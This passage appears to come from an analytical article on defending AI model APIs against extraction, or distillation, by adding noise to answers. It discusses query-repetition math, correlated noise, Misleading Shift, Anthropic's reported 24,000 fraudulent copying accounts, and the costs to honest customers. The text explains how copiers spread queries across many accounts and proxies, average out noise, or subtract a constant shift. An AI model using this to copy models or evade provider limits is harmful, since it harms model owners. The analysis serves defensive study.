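| 1 | 100,000 | 0.0101σ² |
| 10 | 10,000 | 0.0111σ² |
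| 50 | 2,000 | 0.020σ² |
| 80 | 1,250 | 0.050σ² |
| 200 | 500 | the answers don't determine the weights |

Repeating queries never helps here. It does little harm while there are many distinct inputs, but a lot as their number falls toward the 1,000 unknown weights. A copier with a limited budget and a large supply of inputs should therefore query each input once. Repeating makes sense for a copier who has money left but no more useful inputs, for example because only a few thousand scans of a rare disease exist. The Caliber experiment covers that case, while the *CREDIT* experiment covers a copier who must choose between repeats and new inputs.

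### What independent noise does to learning

Noise also affects a copier who sends a new input with every query. *Model Privacy* (Wang, Yang and Ding, 2025) analyses how quickly that copier's error falls as the number of queries n grows. It measures a defence by its privacy level, which is the minimax risk for the whole function the model computes rather than for the logits of one input.

For a linear model under independent noise, the error is proportional to σ²/n, as in the weighted-sum example. Their Theorem 3 covers a much larger class of functions, which have d input features and need only be reasonably smooth. In the case where the output changes by at most a fixed multiple of any change in the input, the privacy level is proportional to

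(σ²/n)^(2/(d+2))

as long as the noise isn't extremely small. Theorem 4 adds that no choice of queries leads to a faster rate. Repeating inputs is one such choice, so under independent noise a copier gains nothing in the rate by doing it, and random distinct inputs already achieve the best rate possible.

Wang and colleagues describe a lower bound on the queries needed for extraction as an open problem. Theorem 4 gives one for this class of functions, but it isn't useful for photos. For CIFAR photos, d is 3,072, so the formula implies that halving the error takes 2^1537 times as many queries. Real classifiers are far easier to learn than the worst function in the class, as the surrogates trained on 25,000 photos show.

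The theorem is more informative about the relative cost of noise. Without noise, the error for the same class is proportional to n^(−2/d). Solving both formulas for the number of queries that brings the error down to e, a step that Wang, Yang and Ding don't take, gives

n with noise / n without noise ≈ σ²/e

up to a constant factor, for any d. This is the factor from the weighted-sum example again. In both cases, independent noise multiplies the cost of extraction by roughly the noise variance over the accepted error, and more queries always overcome it.

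Wang, Yang and Ding consider that too weak, and conclude that independent noise usually harms honest customers more than it protects the model. One experiment targeted a language model that detects toxic comments, trained on about 160,000 labelled sentences. If a query and a human label both cost one cent, the owner's labels cost more than $1,000. Without a defence, a copier reached 90% of the model's performance for $10, or about $50 with sentences from a different dataset. Their version of independent noise for a classifier, which randomly shuffles the two probabilities in some answers, hardly slowed the copier down.

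The theorems are consistent with the Caliber results because they describe a copier who can keep collecting answers. With a fixed number of inputs, strong enough noise still lowers a surrogate's accuracy, as it did with 25,000 photos and 12,042 exam questions. *CREDIT*'s test is also consistent with the theorems. It shows that repeating queries is a poor use of a fixed budget, but a copier who avoids repeats can still learn from noisy answers.

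#### Noise that doesn't average out across inputs

Wang, Yang and Ding instead recommend correlating the noise on different inputs. If the correlation between the noise on two queries k apart falls slowly, in proportion to k^(−γ), the privacy level after n queries gains an extra term proportional to σ²n^(−γ). With one input feature, σ = 1, γ = 0.25 and 10,000 queries, and ignoring constant factors, independent noise leaves an error of about 0.002, while correlated noise leaves about 0.1.

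In the extreme case, every answer has the same constant error, and no number of queries can average it out. Misleading Shift, a defence for classifiers, works much like this. It finds the most common class among the copier's queries, adds a constant to that class's log probability in every answer, and rescales the probabilities. In the toxic-comment experiment, it led the surrogate to put most sentences in the same class.

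With two classes, however, Misleading Shift changes the log-odds of every answer by the same amount, so the sentences keep their order from least to most toxic. A copier with a few correctly labelled sentences could estimate the shift and subtract it. Independent noise can't be removed by subtracting a single number, but it is easier to average out.

### Query limits and 24,000 accounts

Noise like Caliber's therefore makes copying more expensive but doesn't prevent it. Wang and colleagues call their defence "a cost-amplification mechanism, not a denial one". How much it helps depends on what the attack costs without noise. At one cent per query, the 25,000-photo attack costs $250 with one query per photo and $4,000 with 16. If noise also made the $10 toxic-comment attack 16 times as expensive, that attack would cost $160, still far less than labelling the data.

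The multiplier matters more if the provider can cap M and so prevent the copier from making the extra queries. Wang and colleagues suggest, as future work, raising the noise as a suspected account's total number of queries grows.

Reports of real copying show that limits on individual accounts are hard to enforce. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI developers of copying its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It counted more than 150,000 exchanges by DeepSeek, 3.4 million by Moonshot AI and 13 million by MiniMax. The attributions are Anthropic's own, based on evidence such as IP addresses, request metadata and payment methods.

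The more than 16 million exchanges average roughly 700 per account, which a busy honest customer could easily exceed. Capping each account's repeats wouldn't help much either. Even if each account could send an input only once, 16 accounts would be enough for the strongest averaging attack in the Caliber experiment. That attack's 400,000 queries would average about 17 per account across 24,000 accounts. A limit on each account's total queries low enough to prevent the attack would make the API useless to almost everyone.

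A provider could instead count how often each input arrives across all accounts. Exact repeats are easy to count, but many honest customers send the same common prompts, and the count misses near-duplicates. Input-fixed noise makes exact repeats useless to an attacker without any counting, as long as the noise doesn't also depend on the account. If it does, an attacker gets a fresh draw from each new account.

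The copiers Anthropic described collected text, including written-out reasoning, code and examples of tool use. Nothing in Anthropic's description suggests that they were averaging out noise. They typically sent variations on one prompt tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. This is closer to sending many distinct inputs than to repeating the same ones, so a cap on M would have done little to stop them. Proxy services that resell access replaced banned accounts with new ones. One of them ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copiers' traffic with unrelated customers' requests.

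Eight months later, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence of a drop of around 90 to 99% in the data that copiers collect. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*, the new measures restrict how reasoning data moves between accounts, block extraction attempts with a two-stage classifier, and penalise persistent abusers with bans, usage caps and charges for blocked queries. None of these measures adds noise to scores, but the charges resemble Caliber's multiplier because they make every failed attempt cost money.

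The estimate covers only Claude's reasoning, which copiers value most. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* reports that the estimate rests on internal evaluations and that Anthropic doesn't know how long the measures will withstand new techniques. It also says that Anthropic banned some accounts less than two hours after a campaign began. Fast detection matters for Caliber too, because accounts get clean answers until the provider flags them.

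### The cost to honest customers

Detectors also flag honest customers. Wang and colleagues argue that because their defence only degrades an account's answers, a provider can flag accounts more readily than it could ban them. That would catch more copiers, but it would also flag more honest customers.

Suppose a service has a million honest accounts and 24,000 fraudulent ones used to copy its model, and it gives noisy answers to every account its detector flags. If the detector catches 90% of the fraudulent accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones, it flags 21,600 fraudulent accounts and 10,000 honest ones, so nearly a third of the accounts that receive noisy answers are honest. With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, that share falls to about 4%.

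The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports a false-positive rate below 0.1% for Anthropic's new system. If that figure refers to requests, the system could block just under 1,000 of every million legitimate ones. Clubic reports that since 24 September 2026 the company has charged for some blocked requests, even when the customer was honest and got no answer. It also reports that several developers had to change their software to comply with the new restrictions.

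Under Caliber, a wrongly flagged customer can lose more accuracy than a copier does. In the image test at the 75% setting, the customer's answers were 16.8 points less accurate than the clean model's, while the copier's surrogate models lost at most 10.8 points. A copier can average the noise over 25,000 photos, but a customer who needs an answer about one photo can't. The customer could average repeated answers only if each query drew fresh noise, and this would cost several times as much.

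The harm also depends on how the customer uses the answers. A customer who reads only the top label notices nothing until that label changes, but one who uses all the scores, for instance to decide which cases need a human check, gets altered numbers even at mild noise settings. Wang and colleagues say these customers have the greater need for a way to appeal. They also want providers to check whether the detector flags some groups of customers unfairly, to restore clean answers after lifting a flag, and to keep the noise out of safety-critical uses.
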